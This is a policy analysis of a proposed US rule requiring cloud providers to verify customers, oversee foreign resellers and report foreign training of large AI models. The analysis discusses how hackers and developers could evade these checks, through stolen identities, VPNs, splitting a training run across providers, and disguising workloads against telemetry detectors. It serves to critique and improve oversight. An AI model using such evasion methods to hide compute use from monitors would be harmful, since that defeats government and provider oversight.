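### How attackers get past a check at sign-up

A hacker abroad could buy an American's name, address and card number from a criminal market, then use a virtual private network to get an American IP address and an internet telephone service to get an American number. Most of the details would match because they belong to a real person, so the provider would reasonably conclude that the customer is a U.S. person. The rule would then not apply to the account, while an honest engineer in Nairobi would have to send in a passport.

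Stricter checks would catch some impostors. A stolen name and card number are much less useful if the provider compares an identity document with a live image of the customer's face. But the proposed rule did not clearly require this comparison for anyone, least of all for people who appeared to be American. Several people who briefed NSTAC thought state-backed groups, which worry investigators most, were also the most likely to get around the checks. NSTAC also heard that the rule could enlarge the market for stolen identities, because attackers would need more of them.

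Even a perfect identity check at sign-up can't stop someone from hijacking the account later. If a thief steals a verified customer's password, the provider's records still identify the customer rather than the person using the account. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for stolen IaaS credentials, often for dormant accounts, whose owners may be slow to notice an intruder.

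BIS had anticipated part of this problem. The login records could show that someone had started using an account from an unfamiliar place, and BIS asked whether providers should identify foreign users again when they returned to an account after more than two years. But a thief with an American IP address might still go unnoticed, and two years is a long time to leave a dormant account without a new check.

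### The government's case

BIS also wanted the records for investigations, where they could have been useful even if they deterred few attackers. Without the rule, a subpoena or court order might produce only an email address and a payment method. With it, investigators would also have received a name, address, telephone number and login history, in much the same form from every provider, and could have spent less time on requests that produced nothing useful. The two-year retention period would have helped with accounts that hackers had already abandoned.

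Even false records can help with attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. A hacker who opens twenty accounts under different stolen names may reuse a telephone number or a cryptocurrency wallet, and investigators can then connect attacks that had looked unrelated. They might also find victims who did not know they had been attacked. BIS said that hackers' quick moves between servers made victims harder to identify.

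NSTAC's main finding was about whether checks would reduce abuse, so it does not rebut this argument. The committee thought attribution was more achievable after an attack than at sign-up, though slow and expensive. But company representatives told NSTAC that identity checks had not been shown to help investigations after an attack. One official said that the information investigators need varies from case to case, which weakens the argument for a fixed list of information.

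The government's other argument was that banks already check their customers' identities. Banks have run compulsory checks on a large scale for many years, and some of NSTAC's briefers considered them a good model. Others pointed out that people expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account. ITIF added that banks can see the transactions they report on, while IaaS providers generally cannot see what their customers are doing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce noted that banks everywhere follow shared international standards, which cloud companies lack. Some financial-sector representatives told NSTAC that their own checks were of limited use. The banking precedent therefore supports the view that cloud companies could carry out the checks, but provides little evidence on whether the checks would reduce hacking.

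Friedman reported that Microsoft asked for less data collection, which fits this mixed picture fairly well. In the example of the Portuguese company, the login history and payment details would probably help an investigator more than the home address of a shareholder who never uses the account. A shorter list of required data could have kept most of what is useful to investigators and required less from honest customers.

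### Finding out whether checks work

ITIF wanted Commerce to scrap the plan or, if it went ahead, to set criteria in advance and review whether the checks deterred attackers or only made them change their methods. The yearly certificates would not have shown this, because they would have included the number of customers who failed verification, some of them honest people without the right papers, but not the attackers who passed. A better test would compare abuse at similar providers before and after they introduced checks, and track where the attackers went next.

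Some customers turned away by identity checks would probably go to "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. These hosts were still a concern in November 2025, well after the comment period, when the National Security Agency joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others in publishing guidance to help internet service providers and network defenders deal with them.

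Several of NSTAC's briefers warned in 2023 that identity checks could push attackers toward uncooperative providers abroad. If that happened, abuse of American clouds might fall while the number of attacks stayed the same. Investigators who depend on American court orders would find it harder to get records, though agencies that collect intelligence overseas might gain opportunities.

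## Customers who buy through resellers

The proposed rule made each American provider responsible for its foreign resellers' identity checks as well as its own, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not want hackers to avoid the checks by renting American servers from a foreign reseller.

### Why cloud companies sell through middlemen

A cloud company can serve customers almost anywhere, but it may have no staff in a customer's country to sell the product, extend credit or answer the phone. Distributors and resellers do this work. Microsoft's *Indirect provider tasks in Partner Center* describes a two-tier model, in which a distributor buys subscriptions from Microsoft and offers them to customers through smaller resellers. The model suits resellers without their own system for managing customers, according to Microsoft's *Indirect reseller tasks in Partner Center*. Most distributors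 will also manage a reseller's financing and credit terms, as Microsoft's *Transition from Cloud Solution Provider direct-bill partner to indirect reseller* explains. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a similar scheme, in which resellers can hand their billing and operations to a distributor, according to its *Distribution program*.

These arrangements split up the information about a customer. In AWS's end customer account model, the reseller owns a management account that receives the bill. The customer owns the accounts that use the service and registers them under its own email domain. In *AWS Account Resale Models*, the reseller SoftwareOne says that it pays AWS and the customer pays SoftwareOne. Under AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers*, a customer that switches from buying directly to buying through a distributor must replace its tax details with the distributor's name, address and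 registration number.

AWS still has a contract with a customer who buys through a reseller. Its reseller terms require an end customer to accept a services agreement before the customer's accounts can join the program (AWS, 2021). In November 2025, AWS announced an option that lets a partner take over financial responsibility while the customer keeps full control of its management account (AWS, 2025).

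When a customer buys through a reseller, there may be no single company that has all the information the proposed rule covered. The reseller usually knows the customer's name and how it pays. The provider measures usage and can record the internet addresses people log in from. Neither necessarily knows who owns the customer. Yet the rule would have required a foreign reseller to collect all of this, including login times it might be unable to see.

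### What providers had to demand of foreign resellers

Section 7.303 applied to any American provider that allowed foreign resellers to resell its products, by contract or otherwise. The provider had to ensure that each reseller maintained and followed a written customer identification program (CIP) much like the provider's own. It also had to keep a copy of each reseller's CIP and give it to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request.

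Proposed section 7.304 also required a provider to notify Commerce of a new foreign reseller's customer identification program (CIP) before supplying that reseller, and to certify every foreign reseller's CIP each year. For these filings, the provider had to collect from each reseller the same details that the provider reported about itself, including where the reseller's foreign customers were.

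The proposal required a provider to "take steps to close" a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working customer identification program (CIP) or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent malicious use. The provider had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship otherwise increased the risk of malicious use.

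It is unclear whether the 30 days would run from the first evidence of a failure or from when the provider learned that the reseller had not fixed it. The preamble seems to start the clock at the first evidence and does not mention a chance to fix the failure. It also refers to closing the accounts "associated with the activity", while section 7.303 refers to the reseller's whole account. The difference is large for a distributor with hundreds of honest customers, and the section has no procedure for moving them elsewhere. A provider could perhaps bill these customers directly if they owned their accounts, as in the AWS model, but this would be harder if the reseller owned everything.

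The proposal's cross-references are also inconsistent. Section 7.303(b) required a foreign reseller to recheck its customers' information periodically, but sections 7.302(c) and 7.303(e) omitted that requirement from their lists.

### American resellers and foreign subsidiaries

Under the proposal, an American reseller would itself have counted as an IaaS provider. It would have certified its own customer identification program (CIP) to Commerce, and its supplier would not have had to supervise it. It could also have adopted the supplier's CIP by agreement instead of writing one. The preamble offered this option only to American resellers, although a provider could presumably have drafted a model program for its foreign resellers.

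BIS did not know how many American firms the proposal would affect. Its low estimate was 25 providers and no resellers. Its high estimate was 1,837 firms, which added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though BIS acknowledged that most of them probably did not resell IaaS.

The proposal's definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as several commenters had requested in 2021. It included foreign branches because a branch is legally part of the American company. An American provider's Irish branch would therefore have had to run a customer identification program, but its Irish subsidiary would not have had to run one as a provider.

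But the proposal might still have covered the subsidiary as a foreign reseller. If the subsidiary sells access to its parent's servers to European customers under its own contracts, it is a foreign company obtaining an American service to supply to others. The definitions don't make clear whether a parent's internal arrangement with its subsidiary is an "account". If so, the parent would have to certify the subsidiary's CIP every year. Otherwise, customers who sign with the subsidiary might avoid the checks altogether.

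### A sale with two middlemen

Suppose an American provider supplies a distributor in Singapore. The distributor supplies a reseller in Jakarta, which rents servers to a shipping company in Surabaya. The distributor has an account with the American provider and is clearly a foreign reseller, but the Jakarta firm has an account only with the distributor.

Section 7.301 defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has established an IaaS account to supply the service to a third party. The definition does not specify who must have issued the account, so the Jakarta firm seems to qualify. The preamble, however, describes an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider", which the Jakarta firm does not have.

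| Company | If the Jakarta firm is a foreign reseller | If it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American provider | Must certify CIPs for the distributor and the Jakarta firm | Must certify a CIP for the distributor only |
| Singapore distributor | Must verify the Jakarta firm and its owners | Must verify the Jakarta firm and its owners |
| Jakarta reseller | Must verify the shipping company and its owners | Has no duty to verify anyone |
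| Shipping company | Must identify itself to the Jakarta firm | May face no identity check |

The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since under the narrower one a hacker could avoid the checks by buying one step further down the chain. Executive Order 13984 also refers to verifying any foreign "sub-lessee". But the broader reading would make the American provider responsible for a firm it has no contract with and may never have heard of. The provider could require the distributor to impose the same duties on its own resellers, but would depend on the distributor to identify them. BIS could have settled the question by adding a few words about accounts obtained through another reseller.

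The answer might also depend on the provider's contracts. If the shipping company had accepted the American provider's own services agreement, as AWS requires of end customers in its distribution program, it would arguably be that provider's customer. The provider would have to verify it directly, regardless of what the Jakarta firm did. The gap would matter most where resellers hold the accounts and their customers never sign anything with the provider.

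### When the AI reports were due

Foreign resellers would also have had to report covered transactions, meaning deals that result or could result in a foreign person training a reportable AI model. The reseller would have sent its report to the American provider, which would have forwarded it to Commerce.

Section 7.308 gave the reseller 15 calendar days to report a transaction to the provider, counted from the transaction or from when either of them knew about it. The provider had to forward the report within 30 calendar days of the transaction. These deadlines work if the reseller knows from the start what the customer is doing. But if a customer rents a cluster of chips without explaining why, the reseller might not find out until day 40 that the customer is training a covered model, and the provider's deadline will already have passed.

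| | Reseller knows on day 0 | Reseller learns on day 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reseller must report to the provider by | Day 15 | Day 55 |
| Provider must forward the report by | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Provider's position if the reseller uses its full 15 days | 15 days left | 25 days late |

In the second case, the provider misses its deadline ten days before the reseller discovers anything. A separate clause also requires the provider to file its own report within 15 days of when "the provider or reseller" has knowledge, so that report would be due on day 55, the same day as the reseller's report to the provider.

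Under the proposed rule, an ordinary rental that later turns into one that could train a covered model becomes a covered transaction at that point. A provider could argue that its 30 days started with the change, so if the customer changed its plans on day 38, the deadline would be day 68. This argument doesn't help when the customer had intended to train the model all along.

A penalty in the day-40 case seems unlikely, because the provider had to report only what it knew or should have known. But a company should not have to rely on an enforcement official's discretion when it misses a deadline it could not have met. BIS could have fixed this by counting the provider's deadline from the day it received the reseller's report.

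The proposed rule gave resellers more leeway for failing to report AI training than for failing to check identities. For a reporting failure, the provider would notify the reseller of the suspected violation and ask for written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would suspend service, and could resume it after receiving adequate assurances. BIS could have used the same procedure for identity checks, since it gives the reseller a clear chance to respond.

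### Customer lists and contracts

i2Coalition objected that the rule ignored how companies divide up customer information. The owner of the servers may have no reason to know who the end customer is, and resellers guard their customer lists as valuable assets. The coalition said that making them share this information with their suppliers would cause significant commercial harm. The concern is reasonable, because many cloud providers also sell directly and could approach a reseller's best customers themselves.

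The objection is stronger for AI reports than for identity checks. Under sections 7.303 and 7.304, the reseller would keep its customers' names and documents, and send the provider its written procedures and some totals. Those totals could be commercially sensitive, since they would show the provider how large the reseller's business was and where it operated, but they would not identify its customers. An AI report would give the provider the customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners. BIS could not easily have let resellers send these reports straight to Commerce, because Executive Order 14110 required them to go through the provider. But it could have forbidden providers to use the information for sales.

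SIIA pointed out that existing contracts with resellers and foreign customers probably did not allow for the new AI reports, so companies would have to renegotiate those contracts. BIS had anticipated similar trouble. It expected to give providers up to a year to bring their foreign resellers' CIPs into compliance, and it asked commenters about the contractual difficulties of dropping a reseller that did not comply. A year might be enough to change standard terms, but a large distributor with a long contract could refuse, or ask for something in return.

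### What a provider can see from outside

BSA said American providers cannot see into a reseller's environment, so they cannot judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. It asked BIS to remove lack of good faith as a ground for closing a reseller's account. BSA also said it was unclear how a provider would assess whether a reseller increased the risk of misuse. Taken literally, that second test would count any increase, however small, and almost any additional sales channel adds some risk.

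BSA's point about good faith is only partly convincing. The duty to close an account began when the provider received evidence, and the provider would receive some evidence without seeing into the reseller's systems. If victims keep reporting attacks from servers rented through the same reseller, and the reseller never responds, the provider has some evidence that the reseller isn't acting in good faith. BIS could have replaced "good faith" with events like these that a provider can observe.

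### Checks under another country's laws

CCIA noted that foreign resellers would have to collect personal information even from customers whose servers were outside the United States. Some foreign governments might then demand the records. A reseller in an authoritarian country could hold identity documents and login histories for journalists or dissidents who had chosen an American service partly to keep such information from their own government.

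The reseller would probably have had each customer's name and payment details anyway, but the rule would also have required it to collect ownership information and evidence of identity, and to keep the records for two years. The section on foreign resellers made no exception for a reseller whose local law forbade this. The supplier would have had to stop doing business with that reseller or persuade Commerce to grant an exemption.

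### Reselling a service or building on it

i2Coalition also asked when a company that builds something on rented servers stops being a reseller. Its example was a firm that rents servers to run its own application, to which customers can upload information but on which they cannot run programs. The coalition wanted BIS to say that such a firm was not a reseller. The text already points that way, because a reseller must supply an IaaS product onward, and an application whose customers cannot run their own software does not meet that definition.

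A web host that rents American servers and lets its customers install programs is a harder case. It may add its own control panel, backups and support, but its customers can still run software of their choice. If the host is foreign, it would probably be a foreign reseller even if it saw itself as selling its own product.

The coalition proposed counting as reseller accounts only products that a company bought for resale with the provider's express authorization. Providers would then not be responsible for resellers they did not know about. But this would leave out someone who quietly opens accounts and rents them to strangers, and hackers may look for resellers like that. A better limit would have made providers responsible for resellers they knew about or had good reason to suspect.

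### Whether resellers are the obvious gap

The basic argument for covering resellers is that if providers checked only their direct customers, anyone who expected to fail could buy the same servers from a reseller that did not check identities. SIIA argued that hackers could easily evade the rule by dealing with third parties that mask the real owners of an account. It meant this as a reason to doubt identity checks in general, but it is also a reason to include those third parties if the government goes ahead with checks.

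The proposal's preamble gave no figures for how much abuse passes through resellers. It relied mainly on Executive Order 13984's statement that resellers help foreign actors evade detection. In August 2024, about four months after comments closed, Reuters reported that Chinese organizations were reaching American cloud services through intermediaries. This supports the view that people use this route, but does not show how often hackers do.

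The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the rule might lead hackers to use more "strawman" subscribers, Americans who open accounts on someone else's behalf. An American who rents servers and passes them on to a foreigner for money might legally be a reseller, with a duty to verify the foreigner's identity, but the provider would see only an American customer.

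## Reporting foreign training of large AI models

Section 7.308 of the proposed rule would have required American providers to report to the Commerce Department each deal in which a foreign customer trained, or might train, a large AI model that could help with hacking. The report would have described both the customer and the training run. This requirement would have covered far fewer customers than the identity checks, which applied even to a foreigner renting one small server.

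### Which models counted

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a reportable model had to be technically advanced and potentially useful to hackers. To meet the technical requirement, it needed either the "technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern". *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal note that discusses the proposal, explains that dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

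The model also had to have capabilities that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". BIS's examples included tricking people into giving up passwords, finding flaws in software, flooding websites with traffic, choosing targets and spreading disinformation.

i2Coalition objected that any AI model could meet the capability test in the wrong hands, even one that only generated phone numbers to dial or recombined text. To be safe, a provider would have to report every foreign customer who trained anything. The coalition was right about that half of the definition, since a model that can write a polite email can also write a fraudulent one. The technical half could exclude small models, but nobody could say how many, because "technical parameters of concern" had no fixed meaning. BSA called the phrase imprecise.

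Under section 7.308, a model would be reportable if it met technical conditions that BIS would publish later in interpretive rules. These might include the amount of compute a developer used. Providers could then have compared a training run with the conditions instead of judging the model's capabilities themselves. This would have dealt with i2Coalition's worst case, but BIS published no such conditions with the proposal, so commenters couldn't tell how many customers the duty would cover. The coalition wanted BIS to delay the AI provisions until it had published draft conditions for comment, and it doubted that BIS could lawfully skip that step.

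BIS's definition of training was broad enough to cover fine-tuning, which makes small adjustments to a finished model, so whether a provider had to report it could depend on the missing conditions. Suppose a company in Lagos downloads a large, publicly released model, rents eight chips for a weekend and fine-tunes the model on customer-service transcripts. The model has tens of billions of parameters and can write convincing messages, so it arguably fits the definition of a covered model, although the company used very little compute. A limit on the customer's own compute would exclude this company, but a limit on all the compute ever used to train the model might not.

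### What a provider had to know

The proposal required a provider to report any covered transaction of which it had "knowledge." BIS modeled its definition of that word on the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting sensitive goods and technology. A company has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded what it knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A sales manager who heard that a customer was building a large language model could therefore not ignore it, and the company could not protect itself by telling staff never to ask.

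This standard does not, on its face, require a provider to monitor what its customers do. i2Coalition argued that the proposal presumed providers could monitor and interpret their customers' software, which goes further than section 7.308. But the coalition had some reason to worry, because BIS could also penalize a provider for failing to report a transaction it "should know" about, and that might apply to one that asked too few questions.

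The deadline adds to the doubt. A provider had 15 calendar days from the transaction "occurring" or from having knowledge of it, and BIS did not explain which date governed if they differed. A provider that learned of a training run 60 days after the transaction would be either on time or already 45 days late. (The separate deadlines for resellers had a similar flaw.)

BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on an American provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.

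In another example, an American company buys a stake in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a reportable model, the deal is a covered transaction. The foreign company may not have started planning a particular training run yet, so the investor would be reporting an intention.

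In the other two examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign client, which raised the problem of who counts as a provider. One of them also shows that a deal can become reportable partway through. The model at first falls short of the technical conditions, but changes in the training procedure or new insight into its capabilities give the company reason to believe it will meet them.

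In all four examples, the American company either trains the model itself or has some reason to know what the customer intends. None covers a foreign customer who rents a huge cluster without saying why, which was the case that troubled the industry most. The proposal applied to any transaction that "could result" in reportable training, so a literal reading might include any sufficiently large rental to a foreigner. BIS had apparently considered such customers, because it asked commenters which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model. Renting more than a specified number of chips or hours would have been an obvious candidate.

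### What the report had to contain

In the preamble, BIS described a short report. It would give the customer's contact details, payment details and IP addresses, and state that the training run existed. Section 7.308 itself required much more. The provider also had to report:

- the customer's beneficial owners
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
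- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the customer stored and protected the model's weights
- security incidents in the last four years that led to unauthorized access to weights or source code, or to other serious damage

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government worried about hackers therefore had good reason to ask how well a developer protected them, but the cloud provider was poorly placed to answer. It would know which chips it had rented out and could estimate the number of computing operations, but only the customer would know its own history of break-ins. BSA said that providers generally had no access to this information and that contracts and some local laws limited what they could look at.

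A provider could have asked its customer the questions, but it would have had to certify that the answers were "true, correct, and complete" and file a correction within 15 days of learning that they were not. The answers would have covered four years of the customer's security record, which few companies would be comfortable certifying. BIS could also have demanded further information, within 15 days, about anything that raised national security concerns.

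The objection is strong, and BIS could have addressed it easily. Executive Order 14110 did not require the security questions, so BIS was free to drop them or ask the customer directly.

### The interim threshold in numbers

Order 14110 set a provisional test to apply until Commerce set its own technical conditions. A model met the test if it required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and was trained on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

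An operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $139 million.

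The cluster condition uses the theoretical maximum, so the 40 percent doesn't matter. Dividing 10^20 by 10^15 gives 100,000 chips.

| Chips in the cluster | Maximum capacity (operations per second) | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Meets the cluster condition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 116 days | No |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | 58 days | No |
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 29 days | Yes |
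| 200,000 | 2 × 10^20 | 14 days | Yes |

A foreign developer could therefore rent 50,000 of these chips for a little over two months, pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the test because the cluster was too slow. With chips two and a half times as fast, 40,000 would be enough to meet the cluster condition. The order also did not specify the numerical precision of an operation. Many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on which precision the provider used to count.

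BSA's suggested threshold of 10^26 operations, with no mention of a cluster, would have avoided these problems. BSA conceded that its threshold could catch customers who used that much compute for something other than training, because providers could not tell the difference, and that it would miss powerful smaller models. BSA still thought it more objective than BIS's definition.

### What the bill reveals

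Three months before BIS published its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a different version in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would check only customers whose compute use crossed a high threshold, initially around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. One advantage they saw over chip export controls was that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, while the US government loses control of a chip once it has left the country.

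Their scheme relied on billing. Providers charge for chips by the hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into a total number of operations without looking at any code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) calls this compute accounting and notes that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on the size of any single training run by that customer.

The provider could use this limit to rule out nearly all its customers from their invoices alone. Even if the chips in the example above ran at full speed the whole time, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours. A customer who rented fewer than that cannot have reached the threshold on those machines.

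i2Coalition said that providers had no way of knowing when customers were training any AI model. That may be true of a small web host, but under a compute threshold the host would not need to know. It has no customer with 28 million chip-hours and perhaps no AI chips at all. The coalition's objection works much better against BIS's capability test than against a number.

When usage is above the limit, the bill shows that the customer had enough compute to train a very large model, but not whether it did. It might instead have trained fifty smaller models or used the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions. Inference can also take enormous amounts of compute. Egan and Heim acknowledged that providers would have trouble verifying customers' stated purposes. A customer's order offers some clues, such as the number of chips and how the customer wants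 them connected.

| Kind of data | What a provider can learn | Does the provider have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours, upper limit on operations | Yes |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the activity resembles training | Yes |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Some providers collect it |
| Code, data and training settings | What the model is and what it learns from | No, by design |

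The table is based on the findings of Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. According to the interviews, providers often already measured clusters and individual machines to improve their services. This weakens the industry's claim that providers cannot see workloads, because many can observe how the machines behave even though they cannot read the workloads themselves.

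The last row describes a real barrier. Lu notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work inside the hardware so that even the provider cannot read the data during processing. Measuring power or traffic will not show whether a model is good at finding software flaws. Yet part of BIS's definition of a reportable model depended on the facts that providers are least able to see. Lu pointed out that by defining these models partly by their capabilities, BIS had gone beyond compute figures and brought in the model's inputs and training data.

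Some specialists in AI governance backed the general approach. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a comment on export controls by Heim and Egan, recommended a KYC scheme that would build on Order 14110's requirements. In the 2024 docket, the Center for AI Policy supported the reporting duty.

### Telling training from other work

Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large training runs are recognizable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside internet. They judged that providers could probably identify training at this scale. They were more cautious about programs that automatically sort workloads into categories. One earlier study had reached about 95 percent accuracy, but mostly on workloads the researchers had run themselves and on a few types of hardware. Even a 5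 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

Later experiments were better at detecting training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine routine readings from each chip every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings exposes the customer's code or data. Over 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook 3.06 percent of the other runs for training.

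That error rate is manageable only if the provider checks billing first. If it applied the classifier once to 10,000 foreign customers who were not training anything, it would wrongly flag about 306 of them. If it first set aside everyone whose bill ruled out a large training run, and 50 customers remained, it would wrongly flag one or two. Staff could then ask those customers what they were doing.

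*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar result by another method, which measures the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 chip from outside. Using 930 five-second recordings, a classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before. Outside measurement matters because whoever controls the machine can falsify software readings.

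A customer who rents a whole server usually controls its operating system, so they could tamper with the data the chip reports about itself. The provider could still take its own measurements because it owns the building and the power supply.

Both teams also tried disguising training as other work, and their detectors caught most attempts but did worse against the hardest disguises.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used at most eight chips at a time, while a reportable run might use 100,000. Very large runs are probably easier to recognize, since the classifier identified at least 99.6 percent of the training that used several chips, but nobody has shown this at full scale in a working cloud. The results also came two years after the comment period, so a provider in April 2024 had better grounds for doubting that it could tell training from inference than it would have had after them.

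*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as developers get more from fine-tuning and from letting finished models compute longer before answering. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from how well they did, already combines both kinds of work. A classifier trained on today's patterns would need regular updating.

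### A run split between several providers

Suppose a foreign developer divides a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20 percent above the reporting threshold, equally among four American providers. At 40 percent utilization, each provider bills for about 21 million chip-hours. A reportable run would take at least 28 million, so each provider correctly concludes that its own machines did not carry out 10^26 operations.

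Each provider knows the size of its own share and may recognize it as training, but it does not know that the other three are running shares of the same model's training. Under the "knowledge" standard it would probably have nothing to report. If the developer used several data centers at once, the run might also fall outside the interim test, which required a single cluster in one place.

Banks have dealt with the same tactic for decades. When the US government required them to report cash transactions over $10,000, customers began splitting large sums into smaller transactions to avoid the reports. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. Section 7.308 contained no similar ban on splitting up a training run.

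Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to catch customers who bought compute from several companies. They warned that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors and asked the government to publish guidance. Commerce could have avoided the problem by collecting the data itself. If providers had reported every foreign customer above, say, a tenth of the threshold, officials could have added up each customer's use across providers. They would also have received more reports about customers whose activity was of no concern.

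Rahman and Tajdari note that the case for detecting split runs assumes that every provider can reliably classify the work on its own chips. US officials would also get no information about any part of a run done on a foreign provider's machines. BSA proposed an international framework in which developers would report their compute to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. This would cover foreign clouds too, at least in countries that joined.

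### Taking the customer's word

i2Coalition asked BIS to let providers rely on their customers' certifications. A foreign customer would state whether its model met the technical conditions, and a provider that relied on the statement would have met its obligation. Otherwise, the coalition argued, providers would in effect have to report every transaction with a foreign customer.

There is a good argument for getting this information from the customer, who knows what it is training, how long the run will take and how it protects the weights. But the customers who most concerned BIS would also be the most willing to lie, and American officials would often have trouble punishing a company abroad for a false statement.

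i2Coalition cited a more careful model in its discussion of identity checks. US communications rules let television distributors rely on certain certifications from their program suppliers, unless the distributor knows or should know that a certification is false. Under a similar rule, a cloud provider could accept an ordinary statement but would have to act on obvious contradictions.

Some contradictions would be easy to notice. If a customer certifies that it is using 100,000 chips to run a public chatbot, but the cluster sends almost nothing to the internet for a month, the provider has good reason to ask questions, because a chatbot has to send answers to its users. The provider can notice the low traffic without reading any of the customer's data.

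Heim and colleagues recommended that providers list the hardware configurations they sell that can handle very large training runs, verify the identity of anyone who wants one, and collect a declaration of what the customer intends to do. The provider would then check the declaration against automated measurements and follow up on doubtful cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* also suggests that a provider could withhold the machines until the developer proves it has notified the government.

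BSA's plan for customers to file the reports themselves was quite close to the proposal from researchers who wanted cloud companies to act as overseers. Industry lobbyists and these researchers disagreed less about the mechanism than the tone of the docket suggests. The main difference is that under BSA's plan, providers would check only whether a notice existed, while the researchers also wanted providers to compare the notice with the customer's actual use.

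Researchers have begun to test that comparison. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment that measures the electric current flowing to a chip in five-second windows. One detector is a conventional classifier that learns from labeled examples of training. The experiment also uses a replica of the declared work, recorded separately on the same chip, as a reference. A window counts as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step, in which the model's weights are updated. In a very large run, a step can take longer than five seconds, so a provider might need longer recordings.

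Any system of declarations also needs credible penalties. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

### How well 10^26 tracks capability

Compute became a popular regulatory measure because it is easy to count and because, other things being equal, models trained with more of it can do more. That relationship weakens as developers learn to get better results from the same amount of compute. Egan and Heim expected this in 2023 and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since it might have to fall as training became more efficient or rise if society got better at handling the risks.

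A fixed threshold also covers more developers as compute budgets grow. Egan and Heim reported that the compute used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, it would increase by a factor of 8 to 64 in three years. A threshold that covered only a few exceptional projects in 2023 would cover much more ordinary work at the leading companies by late 2026.

The 10^26-operation threshold is therefore a weak measure of hacking ability today. It probably identifies very well-funded developers, which is useful for a government to know, but a model below it may still be dangerous because its developer may have used a more efficient method, fine-tuned an existing model, or used the extra compute for inference. BIS would have needed its power to revise the technical conditions to keep the reports useful, though BSA disliked that power because providers could not rely on a stable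 benchmark.

Because Section 7.308 covered only training, revising the number would not have helped with hackers who used existing models. A foreign group could download a capable model and run it on rented American chips, and the provider would not have had to report it.

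## The exemption for providers with their own anti-abuse programs

Section 7.306 of the proposed rule let providers ask the Secretary of Commerce for an exemption from running a customer identification program (CIP). To qualify, a provider had to set up an abuse deterrence program (ADP), a written program for finding and stopping misuse of its servers. Most industry groups preferred this to identity checks, but several thought the Bureau of Industry and Security had drafted the exemption too vaguely for anyone to rely on.

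### What an ADP had to contain

An ADP would have centered on "red flags", meaning patterns or activities that suggest possible misuse of an account. The provider would identify the red flags relevant to its products from its past incidents, known weaknesses and outside warnings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples included suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and complaints from victims or the police.

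The provider would also need ways to detect and respond to these signs. It could watch an account more closely, contact the customer, reset passwords, accept only trusted payment methods, close the account or notify law enforcement. It could also decide that no response was needed. It would have to train staff, oversee its resellers and update the program as attackers changed their methods.

The board of directors, one of its committees, or a designated senior manager would approve the program, so a company could have obtained an exemption without its directors seeing the program.

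Commerce would also have considered whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with investigators and joined an industry consortium. Consortium members would develop ways to analyze signs of abuse together without exposing customers' data, and would help smaller providers do the same. Commerce called both "factors", so a provider that did neither might still have qualified.

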